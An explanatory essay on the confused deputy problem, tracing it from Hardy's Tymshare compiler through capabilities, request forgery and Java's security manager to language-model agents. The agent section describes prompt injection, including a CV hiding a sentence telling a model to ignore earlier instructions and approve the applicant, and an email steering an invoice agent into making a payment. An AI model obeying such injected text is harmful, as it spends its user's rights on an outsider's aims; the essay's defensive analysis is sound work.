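# The confused deputy problem, from a compiler that overwrote a billing file to language-model agents

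## The overwritten billing file and what it showed

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own rights for somebody who lacks them. A deputy is any program or person that acts for others while holding rights they may not have, such as a compiler, a web server or a clerk with the key to the records room. The problem belongs to access control, which covers who may do what to which file, account or device. A program can overwrite the wrong file even when nobody has guessed a password or exploited a programming error, and every component works as its designers specified.

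The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system architect at Key Logic. His three-page paper *The Confused Deputy*, published in October 1988, recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" and admits to changing inessential details, so it is more useful as a worked example than as an incident report. The exact facts matter little, since anyone could rebuild the arrangement he describes and get the same result. Security researchers now apply his term to language-model agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out with the rights of a user or a company.

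### The compiler and the three checks

Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a file called FORT in the directory SYSX. A customer started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name built into its code. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let the program itself write files in its home directory, SYSX.

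The billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. Some user learned that name and typed it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the file would have been overwritten either way.

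Hardy considers and rejects three checks that a programmer might add to the code that seems at fault, which writes to whatever file the user names. The compiler could refuse file names in another directory, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the compiler was written before anyone had thought of that name, and the check would be wrong anyway because a person with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Or it could refuse only the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. All three checks fail because they examine only the file's name, which does not show whether this user may write to the file.

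Hardy observes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody marked the compiler with home files license, which changed none of that code. To catch the error in advance, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what to do. Changing the operating system's general rules also caused problems. Each clause that allowed programs to open a new class of files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

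### A narrower right

A more promising repair leaves the compiler's code alone and narrows its access. Home files license let the compiler write anywhere in the SYSX directory, though it needed to write to only one file there. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the rights its task requires. Suppose Tymshare had let the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and nothing else in SYSX.

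A user who now names (SYSX)BILL gets a refusal, because neither the user nor the compiler may write there. A user who names (SYSX)STAT still succeeds, because the operating system finds that the compiler has the right to write that file, and debugging text replaces the statistics. Hardy mentions this only in a parenthesis, reminding anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the same logic in their retelling in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Their compiler may write the billing file to record charges, and a user who names that file for debugging output destroys it. The compiler has, as they put it, no access that it should not have, but it uses that access for the wrong purpose.

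The narrower right is worth having because it limits the damage, and Tymshare would surely have preferred to lose its statistics rather than its bills. But it does not remove the confusion. Alan Karp went further on a mailing list for capability researchers, in a thread that Mark Miller began in March 2026, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*. He wrote that least privilege "doesn't have anything to do with confused deputy". He seems right about the cause, but the statement is too strong as practical advice, because nobody can use a compiler to abuse a right that the compiler does not hold.

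The compiler could refuse the name (SYSX)STAT, which is in its own code, and that would be enough for one private file with one name. But on systems such as Unix a file can have several names, and the list of names to refuse must grow with each private file a program acquires. The check for (SYSX)BILL has the same problem.

### Two masters and four questions

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It gets rights from the user, who lends it his own by running it, and from Tymshare, which gave it the home files license. (Hardy notes that the user's loan also makes Trojan horses possible, where a hostile program abuses the rights of the person who runs it. In the billing case, the compiler was not hostile.) The compiler's authors meant it to write statistics by Tymshare's right and debugging output by the user's, but the system gave them no way to express that in the request.

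Let U be the set of files the user may write, and C the set the compiler may write on its own authority. The system in effect allowed a write to file f whenever f was in U or in C. It should have required f to be in U for debugging output and in C for statistics, but the request to the operating system contained only f and not the purpose, so the system could not apply that rule. The files at risk are those in C but not in U. With home files license, these were all the files in SYSX that the user could not write, and with the narrower right, the only one is (SYSX)STAT. Removing the risk entirely would require giving the compiler no right that its user lacks, and it then could not keep statistics for Tymshare.

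Requiring f to be in both sets does not work either. That rule would protect the billing file, but it would also block writing the statistics, which the user has no right to write, and ordinary output to the user's own directory, which the license does not cover. The request did not specify whose right it was using. Tymshare tried to fix this with a new system call for switching between the two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which attach the right to the reference itself.

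For any other case of this kind, four questions bring out the same structure.

1. Who made the request?
2. Who held the right?
3. Who chose the target?
4. Where did the system check the right?

When the compiler overwrote the billing file at Tymshare, a user had asked for the debugging output and chosen the file it would go to. The compiler held the right to write to that file, and the operating system checked that right when it opened the file. For the compiler's ordinary write to (SYSX)STAT, the compiler also held the right and the system checked it at the same point, but Tymshare wanted the write, and its programmers chose the target when they built the name into the code. The check allowed both writes because it considered only the program and the file, not who wanted the write or who chose the target.

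Karp's one-line definition depends on the third question: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He reports that most people understand it, though often only after several tries. Taken literally, it also covers a web server that returns a public page to anyone who types the address, even though nothing has gone wrong in that case. The definition therefore identifies where the danger lies, but the answers to the other three questions are needed to determine whether anyone was harmed. In reply to Karp, Jonathan Shapiro added a second step, in which the deputy has no way to tie the particular permission it means to use to the resource. Miller then limited that claim to systems without capabilities.

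Confused deputies also occur outside compilers. In 2003, Miller and colleagues called them a common class of security incident and named the World Wide Web among the places where they occur. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a person who is logged in to a bank opens a hostile page in the same browser. The page makes the browser send the bank a payment request, and the browser attaches the login cookie automatically. The hostile page has chosen the payee, using the customer's right to make payments. The bank checks that the cookie is valid but not where the request came from.

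### Permission, authority and related terms

Hardy and many later writers use "authority" to mean the right itself. A narrower vocabulary helps, because that usage obscures a distinction that is central to the billing case.

A permission is an action that the rules let a party take directly. Authority is wider and includes every effect a party can bring about, directly or through others who act for it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), adapt the distinction from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder and illustrate it with Alice, who may read a system's password file, and Bob, who may not. If the rules let Alice send messages to Bob, and she does send him copies of the text, then Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. An auditor can find permissions from the rules alone, but must also know how the programs behave to find authority. The user at Tymshare had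 no permission to write (SYSX)BILL, but he had the authority to destroy it because he could run the compiler, which would write to whatever file he named.

Designation means picking out the particular file, account or person a program is to act on. Typing a file name designates a file but, on most systems, does not grant any permissions.

A program has ambient authority when its rights apply to whatever it names, without it specifying which right it is using. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where doors open by magic for anyone deemed worthy. The usual Unix call for opening a file works this way. The caller supplies a name without choosing a credential, and the call either succeeds or fails. Such rights commonly follow from who or what a program is. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a recent document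 on delegation to software agents, gives authority assigned by identity or role as its example of ambient authority.

An access control list is attached to a resource and specifies who may do what to it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as a list of the "principals" with access to an object, where a principal is the entity that receives authorisations and that the system can hold accountable. Home files license was a mark on a program rather than a list on a file, but Hardy reasonably counts the system among the access-list designs, since it too decided access by comparing the program's identity with the file's name.

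A capability is an unforgeable reference that picks out a resource and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an unforgeable ticket that proves whoever presents it may access the object named on it. Miller and Shapiro also require that designation and permission be inseparable. In writing about AI, "capability" usually means a model's skill, which is an unrelated sense of the word.

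### How an agent becomes a deputy

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To build an agent, developers put such a model in a loop with ordinary software. The software assembles a text from the developers' instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as tools for sending email or querying a database. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request for the software to perform a named operation with given values. The software performs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Many agents also keep a memory between steps, and some, according to the technology news site TechInformed, create sub-agents to handle parts of the job.

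The model holds only text. The

surrounding software holds the rights, through a password, an access token or a service account, and in the simplest designs it attaches that credential to whatever call the model produces. This is ambient authority again, with the model's output in place of the typed file name. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf. It also says that once the agent has tools, a manipulation that used to lead to incorrect text leads to an incorrect action.

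The problem reaches agents in two ways, and the literature uses one name for both.

In one version of the problem, a user with few rights asks an agent with many rights to act. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who types a request to see everyone's salary. The employee isn't permitted to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee obtains the figures. In the paper's formal statement of the condition, R is the set of permitted pairs, and (user, target) is not in R while (agent, target) is. The Tymshare case is almost the same, since there too the deputy had permission to access the target and the requester did not. Because the system knows who is asking, it can test the request against the user's permissions instead of the agent's, though this remedy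 is not always easy to build.

In the other, an outsider's text steers an agent that holds its user's full rights. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which a model treats the outsider's text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. The developers meant the CV as data, but the model receives it in the same run of text as their instructions. David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between the two and only predicts the next token. The possible harm depends on which tools the model can use, so developers have to plan for what an attacker could do with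 direct access to them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows such an attack through a system with several agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking the agent to make a payment or forward some data. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the job was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the request. The service at the end of the chain can confirm who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email, not the user, prompted the call.

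The four questions have different answers in the salary and invoice cases. In the salary case, the employee makes the request openly, chooses the target and lacks the right. In the invoice case, the logged-in user has the right to make payments but never asked for one. The person who wrote the email is the requester in the sense that his words determine what the deputy does, although no part of the system treats him as a party. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the confused deputy by comparing the agent's permissions with the logged-in user's, so its definition does not cover the invoice case, where the user may make the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls exactly that case a confused deputy and summarizes it as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) also treats it as the classic confused deputy, which an attacker can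 now cause through the documents and messages that the agent reads for its task.

The disagreement matters in practice because checking the user's permissions stops the salary query but lets the payment through. Government guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents also includes a confused-deputy scenario, according to TechInformed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the guidance on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

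It is less clear how far the old analysis carries over to language-model agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three differences from the operating-system case. The agent's decisions depend on the prompt and are probabilistic. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, sub-agents and services. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas an older program would have received an explicit call. The last contrast is weaker than it looks, since (SYSX)BILL also reached the compiler as text that somebody typed. But Tymshare's user could choose only where the compiler wrote its debugging output, because the compiler's code fixed the action, while text that reaches an agent can influence both the operation and its target.

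Keeping the read-only limit would have stopped the payment in the invoice case, since an agent doesn't need to make payments to summarise invoices. But if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, it would have needed permission to make payments. A message that changed only the account number would then stay within the permissions the user granted, just as the user who named (SYSX)STAT stayed within the compiler's permissions.

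## The view that naming a resource should carry the right to use it

On the capability view, the mistake at Tymshare came before the system checked any rights, when it let a user name a file he had no right to. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the billing file disappeared and thought them "neat and tidy", but the incident convinced him that they were necessary. Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro later defended capabilities as a general approach to access control, and Tyler Close of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories applied them to the web.

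Miller and colleagues explain the idea by the direction in which references point. An access control list sits with the file and points to the people who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to pick out the file, usually a set of names that all programs share. A capability points from the program to the file, so one reference can both pick out the file and carry the right to use it. They call this property "no designation without authority" ("authority" means a direct right of access) and argue that no access-list system can have it. A 2017 blog essay by Habitat Chronicles bluntly describes the question "who are you?" as "the first step on the road to perdition", though most people expect a system to begin with it.

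### The compiler with two capabilities

In Hardy's repair, the compiler permanently holds a capability to the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output supplies a second capability, for the output's destination. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging text through the second. It needs no file names, and the operating system does not check rights when the compiler writes, because only a party with the right could have supplied the capability.

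A user who now tries the old trick can still type (SYSX)BILL, but the compiler accepts only a reference as a destination, and he can get one only through something he already holds, such as a directory that gives out references to its files. Nothing he holds leads to a writable reference to the billing file, so he cannot even express the bad request. The same is true of (SYSX)STAT, which a narrower license would have left exposed. The compiler holds a capability to STAT, but a user cannot direct debugging text there without supplying his own capability to that file.

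Someone with legitimate access to SYSX, however, can pass the compiler a reference to a file in that directory and have the output written to it. The system needs no rule about whose files may receive which output, since each of the two references carries the right of the party that supplied it.

The compiler's programmers can still mix up the two references and write debugging text into the statistics. Miller and colleagues compare the references to keys. A compiler that holds one key to the billing file and accepts another from the user is safe as long as it uses each for its own purpose, but a program that tries every key on its ring at a locked door is vulnerable again. They accept that removing ambient authority only makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse. Joining designation to the right to use a resource goes further, because an outsider then cannot name a resource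 he may not use. The programmer still has to keep two variables apart, which is much easier than examining every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

### KeyKOS

Hardy and his colleagues built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. It has directories and other traditional facilities, but programs reach all of them through capabilities. Before they started, the designers feared that capabilities would use up most of the machine's storage. Hardy reports that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems, because capabilities replaced several naming schemes and made older security mechanisms largely unnecessary. He describes the performance as excellent and "a pleasant extra".

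Hardy gives no measurements for either claim, and he was an engineer at the company that built the system. Miller and colleagues cite Paul Karger's 1988 doctoral thesis, in which Karger noted that KeyKOS occasionally needed two calls and returns where another capability system needed one. That is little help in judging how either would compare with an access-list system. Hardy's explanation for the small size is still plausible, because a system that uses one mechanism for both naming and protection doesn't need code to keep two mechanisms consistent.

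### File names and open files

Users of ordinary Unix systems already work in both ways, as Miller and Shapiro show with two commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes the two file names as text to the copy program, which has to open the files itself. Because the user might have typed any names, the copy program must be able to read and write every file that the user can, so least privilege does not help here.

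The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect. The shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to the open files. On current systems `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but if the system took them away, the copy would still succeed, and a faulty or hostile `cat` could damage only `bar.txt`.

Tymshare's compiler took its output file by name. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, points out that a caller cannot pass a valid file descriptor without having been allowed to open the file. It answers "sort-of" to the question of whether descriptors would solve the problem of a compiler that runs with rights of its own. The hedge is justified because a compiler that can still open files by name keeps its ambient authority, and any part of its code that accepts a name from a user is still exposed.

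### Letting the user's selection grant the right

In graphical programs, the equivalent of the shell's redirection is the dialog in which a user chooses a file. According to Habitat Chronicles, when somebody clicks "Save" in a word processor, the program normally sends the operating system a request to write to the document, and the system checks whether the user may write there. This check would also succeed for any of the user's other files. Miller and Shapiro make the same complaint about Solitaire. The program needs to draw in its window, respond to the user and perhaps save a game to a file the user specifies, but it runs with enough authority to search the user's email and sell what it finds.

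In the alternative design, the application starts with no access to the user's files. When the user wants to open or save something, the application asks a separate, trusted program to show the file chooser. Once the user selects a file, the trusted program opens it and passes the application a reference to that file alone. The user makes the same clicks as before and sees no permission prompt, because selecting the file grants access to it. Miller and Shapiro list this pattern among recent capability designs under the name Powerbox.

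The design works well for documents that a person picks one at a time. It works less well for a backup program or a compiler, which needs many files that nobody wants to select by hand, so somebody must grant it a whole directory in advance. The trusted chooser also holds all the user's rights to files, so it is itself a deputy. But it is one small program with one job, and hundreds of applications may use it.

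### Passing on less, and taking it back

A bare capability gives complete and permanent access to the resource it refers to, which is often too much. In Miller and Shapiro's answer, Alice can use a resource, Carol, and wants Bob to have limited use of it. She creates a small program that stands between Bob and Carol and gives Bob a reference to that program.

Alice can weaken the right by having the intermediary pass on only certain operations. If Carol is a file and the intermediary forwards read requests but drops write requests, Bob has read-only access. This is called attenuation, and it needs no special operating system feature because a reference to the intermediary is an ordinary capability. Similarly, a user at Tymshare could have given the compiler a reference that let it append to an output file but not read or erase its existing contents.

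Alice can make the right revocable by creating a pair of connected objects. The forwarder, which she gives to Bob, passes every request to Carol. The revoker, which she keeps, can cut the connection. After she uses it, Bob still holds the forwarder, but his requests no longer reach Carol. If Bob had passed the forwarder to Ted, Ted loses access at the same time. David Redell described this method in his 1974 doctoral thesis. KeyKOS could cache the result of such indirect references so that most requests went through quickly.

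Critics had maintained for years that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take a capability back from Bob once he holds it, but Alice can still end his access to Carol, which is what people normally mean by revocation. She has to plan for this in advance, because if she gives Bob a direct reference at the start, there is no revoker to cut him off later.

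### Requests that another site composed

In cross-site request forgery, the attack on the bank customer, the deputy is the web browser. Close's *Web-key* gives the example of a web-mail service that can forward a copy of all incoming mail to another email address. To turn on forwarding, the user fills in a form, which the browser sends to a fixed URL on the mail server.

An attacker puts a copy of the mail service's form on his own site, with his email address already filled in, and adds a script that submits it as soon as the page loads. When a user who has logged in to the mail service visits that page, the mail server receives the same request its own form would have sent, including the user's login cookies. From then on, the attacker gets a copy of the user's mail without ever having learned the password. Close argues that checking who sent a request does not amount to access control,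 because it doesn't establish which of the sender's permissions the sender meant to use. He also finds the word "forgery" misleading, because nobody has forged anything.

The usual defence is a random secret that the mail server hides in its own form and expects to receive back. Browsers prevent one site from reading another's pages, so the attacker cannot copy the secret into his form. Web developers adopted this as a patch for a particular attack. In an undated essay, Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, Close describes it as a step from ambient to explicit authority, since the secret embodies the right to submit that form and whoever makes the request has to supply it. (Waterken is the web server on which he implemented his proposals.)

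Hidden form fields do not protect pages that a browser merely fetches. Close imagines a confidential financial report at an address that an outsider can guess. A blogger puts the report in a borderless frame on his page and asks a company employee for comment before he publishes. The employee's browser fetches the report with the employee's login, so the employee sees it on the blogger's page, assumes the blogger has a copy and may start to discuss it. In clickjacking, which works on the same principle, the attacker lays a transparent copy of another site's page over a game, and a click meant for the game starts a webcam recording.

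Close proposes putting the secret in the address itself, which he then calls a web-key. W3C's *Capability URLs* describes this general practice as one of two broad ways to control access on the web, the other being to require a password or similar token. A secret of 64 random bits adds 13 characters to the address. If a site has issued fewer than a million such secrets and can answer a thousand requests a second, Close calculates that an attacker would have to keep the site fully occupied for 292 years to have an even chance of guessing a secret. The makers of Tahoe-LAFS, a storage system, adopted unforgeable references to defend against request forgery and found that they also simplified sharing. A user could give a friend access by sending the address, even if the friend had no account.

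The problem can also arise without forms or browsers. Close (2010) gives the example of a program that copies a file held by an outside storage service. The program asks the service for the source file's address, reads from that address and writes the contents to a destination on the service. A hostile service can reply with the address of a private document that the program may read but the service may not. The program then reads the document with its own rights and copies it to the service. If the document's address were unguessable, the service could not have supplied it. Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) claims more generally that access lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as one party passes a message to the next.

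Researchers outside the capability tradition accept much of this diagnosis, but agreeing on the cause does not settle the choice of remedy. In a 2013 paper, Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues also attribute request forgery to ambient authority that turns browsers into confused deputies. Their remedy, Allowed Referrer Lists, requires changes to both browsers and servers, and removes ambient authority only for sites that opt in.

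Close claims that nobody can construct a request forgery against a resource that has only an unguessable address, and he appears to be right about the attacks above. In *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Stanford researchers describe a variant, login forgery, that is harder to reconcile with his claim. A hostile page logs the victim in to an honest site under the attacker's account, and what the victim does there happens in that account. A login form normally has to be open to everyone, so its address cannot be secret, and the attacker supplies his own valid credentials. The request names an account and carries the right to use it, as the capability view requires, but the victim can still be harmed.

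Secret addresses can also leak. When a user follows a link, the browser may tell the new site the address of the page that contained the link. If that was the secret address of an email, the new site's operator can then read the email. Close avoids this by putting the secret after a # sign, because browsers leave that part of the address out when they report it to the new site. The secret still leaks if a user pastes the address into the wrong message.

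### The fear that rights would spread

An older objection is that capabilities pass too easily from one program to another. Karger wrote of "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", the problem of running an untrusted program on private data without letting it send the data elsewhere. Much of the literature traced this claim to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. Boebert imagined a system with a secret and a less secret level, in which information may flow up but never down. A program at the lower level has a capability to write at that level and stores it in shared memory. A program at the secret level may read that memory, so it can use the capability to send secrets down.

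Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. KeyKOS and most other capability systems keep the two apart, so the secret program can read the text below it but cannot obtain a right from it. In these systems Alice can pass a right to Bob only if she already has a capability to Bob, and the system's owner can prevent the transfer by never connecting them. KeyKOS confined programs this way, using what it called factories to create new instances of a program. In Miller and Shapiro's simplified version, the supplier provides code that contains no references, and the customer decides which references each new instance receives. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer and seeing that no wires come out of it. Their claim covers only open communication, not hidden signals such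 as variations in a program's running time.

The reply is convincing for operating systems like KeyKOS, but not for web-keys. A web-key is an address with a secret in it, and because it is plain text, it can go wherever text can. Miller and colleagues themselves say that Boebert's result holds for any system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. Systems that let people share access by sending an address, a convenience the makers of Tahoe-LAFS valued, therefore give up confinement.

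Miller thinks academics came to dismiss capabilities because of Boebert's claim and the influential papers that repeated it. He considers the secrecy rules behind the claim almost irrelevant in practice. In the same message, he wrote that he knew of no paper that answered the capability researchers' analysis of the confused deputy.

In 1984 Karger and Andrew Herbert raised a separate objection about auditing. A security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the compromised object, and an access list gives an answer immediately. With capabilities and forwarders, there may be no record linking Bob to Carol. Miller and Shapiro reply that a list of direct permissions misses indirect access in any system. Tymshare is a fair example, since no list attached to the billing file would have included every user of the compiler. This is a good reason not to trust the list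 too much, but an officer in a capability system still has less information to start from.

A lecture at Purdue University acknowledges that capabilities can resolve the confused deputy problem, but raises the questions of how one user would share files with another and whether the roles of programmer and system administrator might become mixed. A user can share a file by passing a reference to it, directly or through a forwarder. The concern about roles is more substantial, because whoever writes or installs a program also decides which references it receives, and in many organisations an administrator would expect to make that decision.

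### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani, Garg and Rezk made a more precise challenge in their 2016 paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They designed a small programming language in which each memory cell has an owner, and code may write to a cell only if it runs with at least the owner's rank. They defined two ways to enforce this rule. Under access control, the system checks the rank at every write. Under capabilities, it checks every value the code computes and stops the program if the value is a reference the code may not write through, so code never holds a reference it may not use.

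One definition of a confused deputy attack starts with a program that has a gap where an attacker may insert any code that runs at the attacker's own rank. The attacker wants to change certain cells. Let H(a, r) be the final value of cell r after the program has run with the attacker's code a. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every such a and r, at least one of two conditions holds.

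- **No control.** H(a, r) = H(b, r) for any other code b, so the attacker's choice of code made no difference to the cell.
- **Direct write.** Some code c, run alone at the attacker's rank, leaves the value H(a, r) in r, so the attacker did not need a deputy.

Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control. The caller puts a source program in one cell. In another, he puts a reference to the protected cell he wants to overwrite. Two different source programs leave different results in the protected cell, which breaks the first condition. The caller could not have written there himself, which breaks the second. Under capabilities, the system stops the caller's code as soon as it tries to produce the reference. The formal result supports Hardy on the case he set out to solve.

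The simplest counterexample is a deputy that copies a number from an open cell into a protected one. The attacker puts 42 in the open cell, and the deputy copies it. If he had put 41 there, the deputy would have copied that instead. He could not have written either number to the protected cell himself, so both conditions fail. He never passed the deputy a reference, so the capability check had nothing to block. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which hostile input reaches a protected database through a web server. In another of their examples, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. In a third, the deputy picks up a reference to a protected cell, and that reference was already in open memory when the program began.

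Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities are enough to prevent confused deputy attacks under two conditions. The privileged code must contain no reference that would let it write to a protected cell the attacker wants to change, and memory must contain no such reference at the start. The privileged code can then never write to those cells. The researchers call these restrictions very strong and say the language becomes useless for almost all practical purposes.

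Some outside influence is legitimate. In their version of the compiler, a customer changes his own bill by submitting a longer program, and this is not an attack. They therefore let the programmer mark a section of privileged code as endorsed if it acts on another party's data on purpose, and they exempt that section from the test. Tymshare's statistics would need the same exemption, since they depended on the programs customers compiled. The proof does not cover whether the endorsed code computes the right bill.

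How much this weakens the capability view depends on what counts as a confused deputy. On Karp's definition, a deputy that copies 42 into a cell of its own choosing is not confused, because nobody else designated the cell. Miller and colleagues claimed only that one common type of the problem cannot occur, in which a malicious party designates a resource he may not access, and the proof does not refute that claim. But they also define a confused deputy more broadly, as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately, and the copying deputy fits that definition. The narrower definition seems closer to Hardy's argument, but a deputy that is not confused in that sense could still write false amounts into a company's billing file.

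Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking for the remaining cases. The system labels each value with the lowest-ranked source that influenced it and, except in endorsed code, refuses to write a low-ranked value to a high-ranked cell. A lighter version tracks only direct copying. It stops the attack with 42 but not the one in which the deputy chooses between two numbers of its own. The full version also tracks which values determined the path the program took. Rajani and colleagues prove that this version prevents every attack covered by their definition, with no conditions on the program beyond the exemption for endorsed code. It has more run-time overhead and stops some harmless programs, including one that copies a low-ranked value to a higher-ranked cell when no attacker's code is present.

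### The cost of rebuilding

Existing systems already contain part of what a capability design needs. Miller and Shapiro say that such a design differs from them more by removing the practice of opening files by name than by adding to how they handle open files. Removing that practice would take the most work, because every program that accepts a file name, such as `cp`, would have to accept an open file instead, and something else would have to open the file for the user.

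Owners of large systems would prefer to convert only the programs at risk, but those programs are hard to identify. In a mailing-list thread, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), Miller wrote that he knew of no automated way to spot likely confused deputies. He suspected this was because most formal models of access control cannot express the problem.

A compromise would be to add capabilities and keep the old mechanisms. Hardy warns that such systems sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages, and he concludes that capabilities must be the foundation. He names no such system, but the compiler can illustrate the problem. If Tymshare had let users pass open files to the compiler but kept home files license for older programs, a user could still have overwritten the billing file by typing (SYSX)BILL wherever the old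 route worked.

Calling something a "capability" does not guarantee the property either. Miller and colleagues discuss "POSIX capabilities", a draft Unix standard that divides up the administrator's powers. One of its flags allows a program to change the owner of any file. The program does not specify when it is using the flag, and the flag does not identify a particular file, so a program that holds it is as easy to confuse as Tymshare's compiler.

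Hardy's warning is probably too strong as a rule for all mixed systems. Unix developers have since built sandboxes in which a program can work only through the file descriptors it receives, while other programs on the same machine run as before. A program inside such a sandbox cannot use the old route, which remained open in the mixed design imagined for Tymshare. The web also allows gradual change, because web-keys work in existing browsers and a site can adopt them for a single page. Until a site adopts them, its server still receives a cookie that identifies the user and must determine from the rest of the request whether the user meant to send that request.

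## The view that each request should state whose rights it uses

On this view, a system can keep its identity-based permissions as long as every request specifies on whose behalf the program is acting. Most organisations already control access with lists of who may read a file or approve a payment, which administrators can change in one place and auditors can read. Replacing these lists with capabilities would be a large job, and the Tymshare incident does not obviously call for it. The operating system there had correct records of both parties' rights, and the only fault was that the compiler's request did not specify whose rights it was using.

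### Choosing between two authorities

Tymshare's staff tried this repair first, adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", as Hardy puts it, before it opened a file. For debugging output, the compiler would switch to the user's rights and ask to open the file "by the authority vested in me by my invoker". The operating system would then check only the user's rights and refuse to open (SYSX)BILL.

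In the earlier notation, a write to file f now requires f to be in U, the user's files, if the request uses the user's rights, or in C, the compiler's files, if it uses the compiler's. This protects (SYSX)STAT as well as the billing file, and the compiler can still record its statistics.

Hardy accepts that the request for the billing file would then fail, as it should, but he objects that the repair led to changes that spread through the system. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities. Programs also had rights to things other than files, under separate mechanisms, and there was no obvious way to extend the new call to them. Hardy also thinks it a sign of poor design that the compiler needed one mechanism to learn which file to write and another to get permission to write it.

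These objections concern overhead and untidiness, and most of them would not apply to a system with two parties and one kind of resource. Older programs are a more serious difficulty. A compiler written before the new call existed never states whose rights it is using, so the system needs a default. Defaulting to both authorities at once leaves every old program exposed until somebody edits it, while defaulting to the user's rights alone breaks old programs that rely on a license. Programmers can make mistakes under either view, by naming the wrong party or by mixing up two capabilities. But forgetting to name a party is easier to overlook, because under the permissive default the program works normally until somebody abuses it.

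### Making the narrower right the default

The designers of Java, a language whose programs often combine code from several suppliers, chose the cautious default. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes how the system groups code into protection domains, each a set of classes with the same permissions. When code asks to open a file, the system checks the chain of calls that led to the request and allows it only if every domain in the chain has the permission, so code that lacks a permission can't gain it by calling code that has it.

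A strict intersection would also have stopped Tymshare's compiler from writing its statistics, and Java's designers met the same problem. An application may have no right to read font files, but the utility that displays its documents has to read them. Java's designers therefore provided the `doPrivileged` method. When the code at position k in the chain calls it, the system ignores the callers before k and requires the permission to be in Pₖ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

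On this model, Tymshare's compiler would write the statistics inside `doPrivileged` and the debugging output outside it. If a user named (SYSX)BILL or (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, the system would refuse the write, with no further work by the programmer. The confusion would return only if the programmer used a file name chosen by the caller inside the privileged section.

Java's developers have since given up the scheme. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) proposed disabling the Security Manager, the component that enforced these checks, and version 24 of the Java development kit no longer lets anyone turn it on. Mullan and Buckley write that the permission scheme was so complex that the Security Manager had always been off by default and hardly anyone used it. Most of the few applications that turned it on granted all permissions to their own code. More than 1,000 methods in Java's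 libraries still had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, for example to read the internal time-zone database for an application with no right to read files. The libraries' maintainers reviewed every change to these methods.

That history weakens the claim that adding the missing fact is the easy option. Each of the 1,200 methods used the library's own rights during someone else's request, as Tymshare's compiler did, so each needed the same care. The Security Manager also confined untrusted downloaded programs, so checking callers accounted for only part of the effort it required. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating-system sandboxes for confining such programs.

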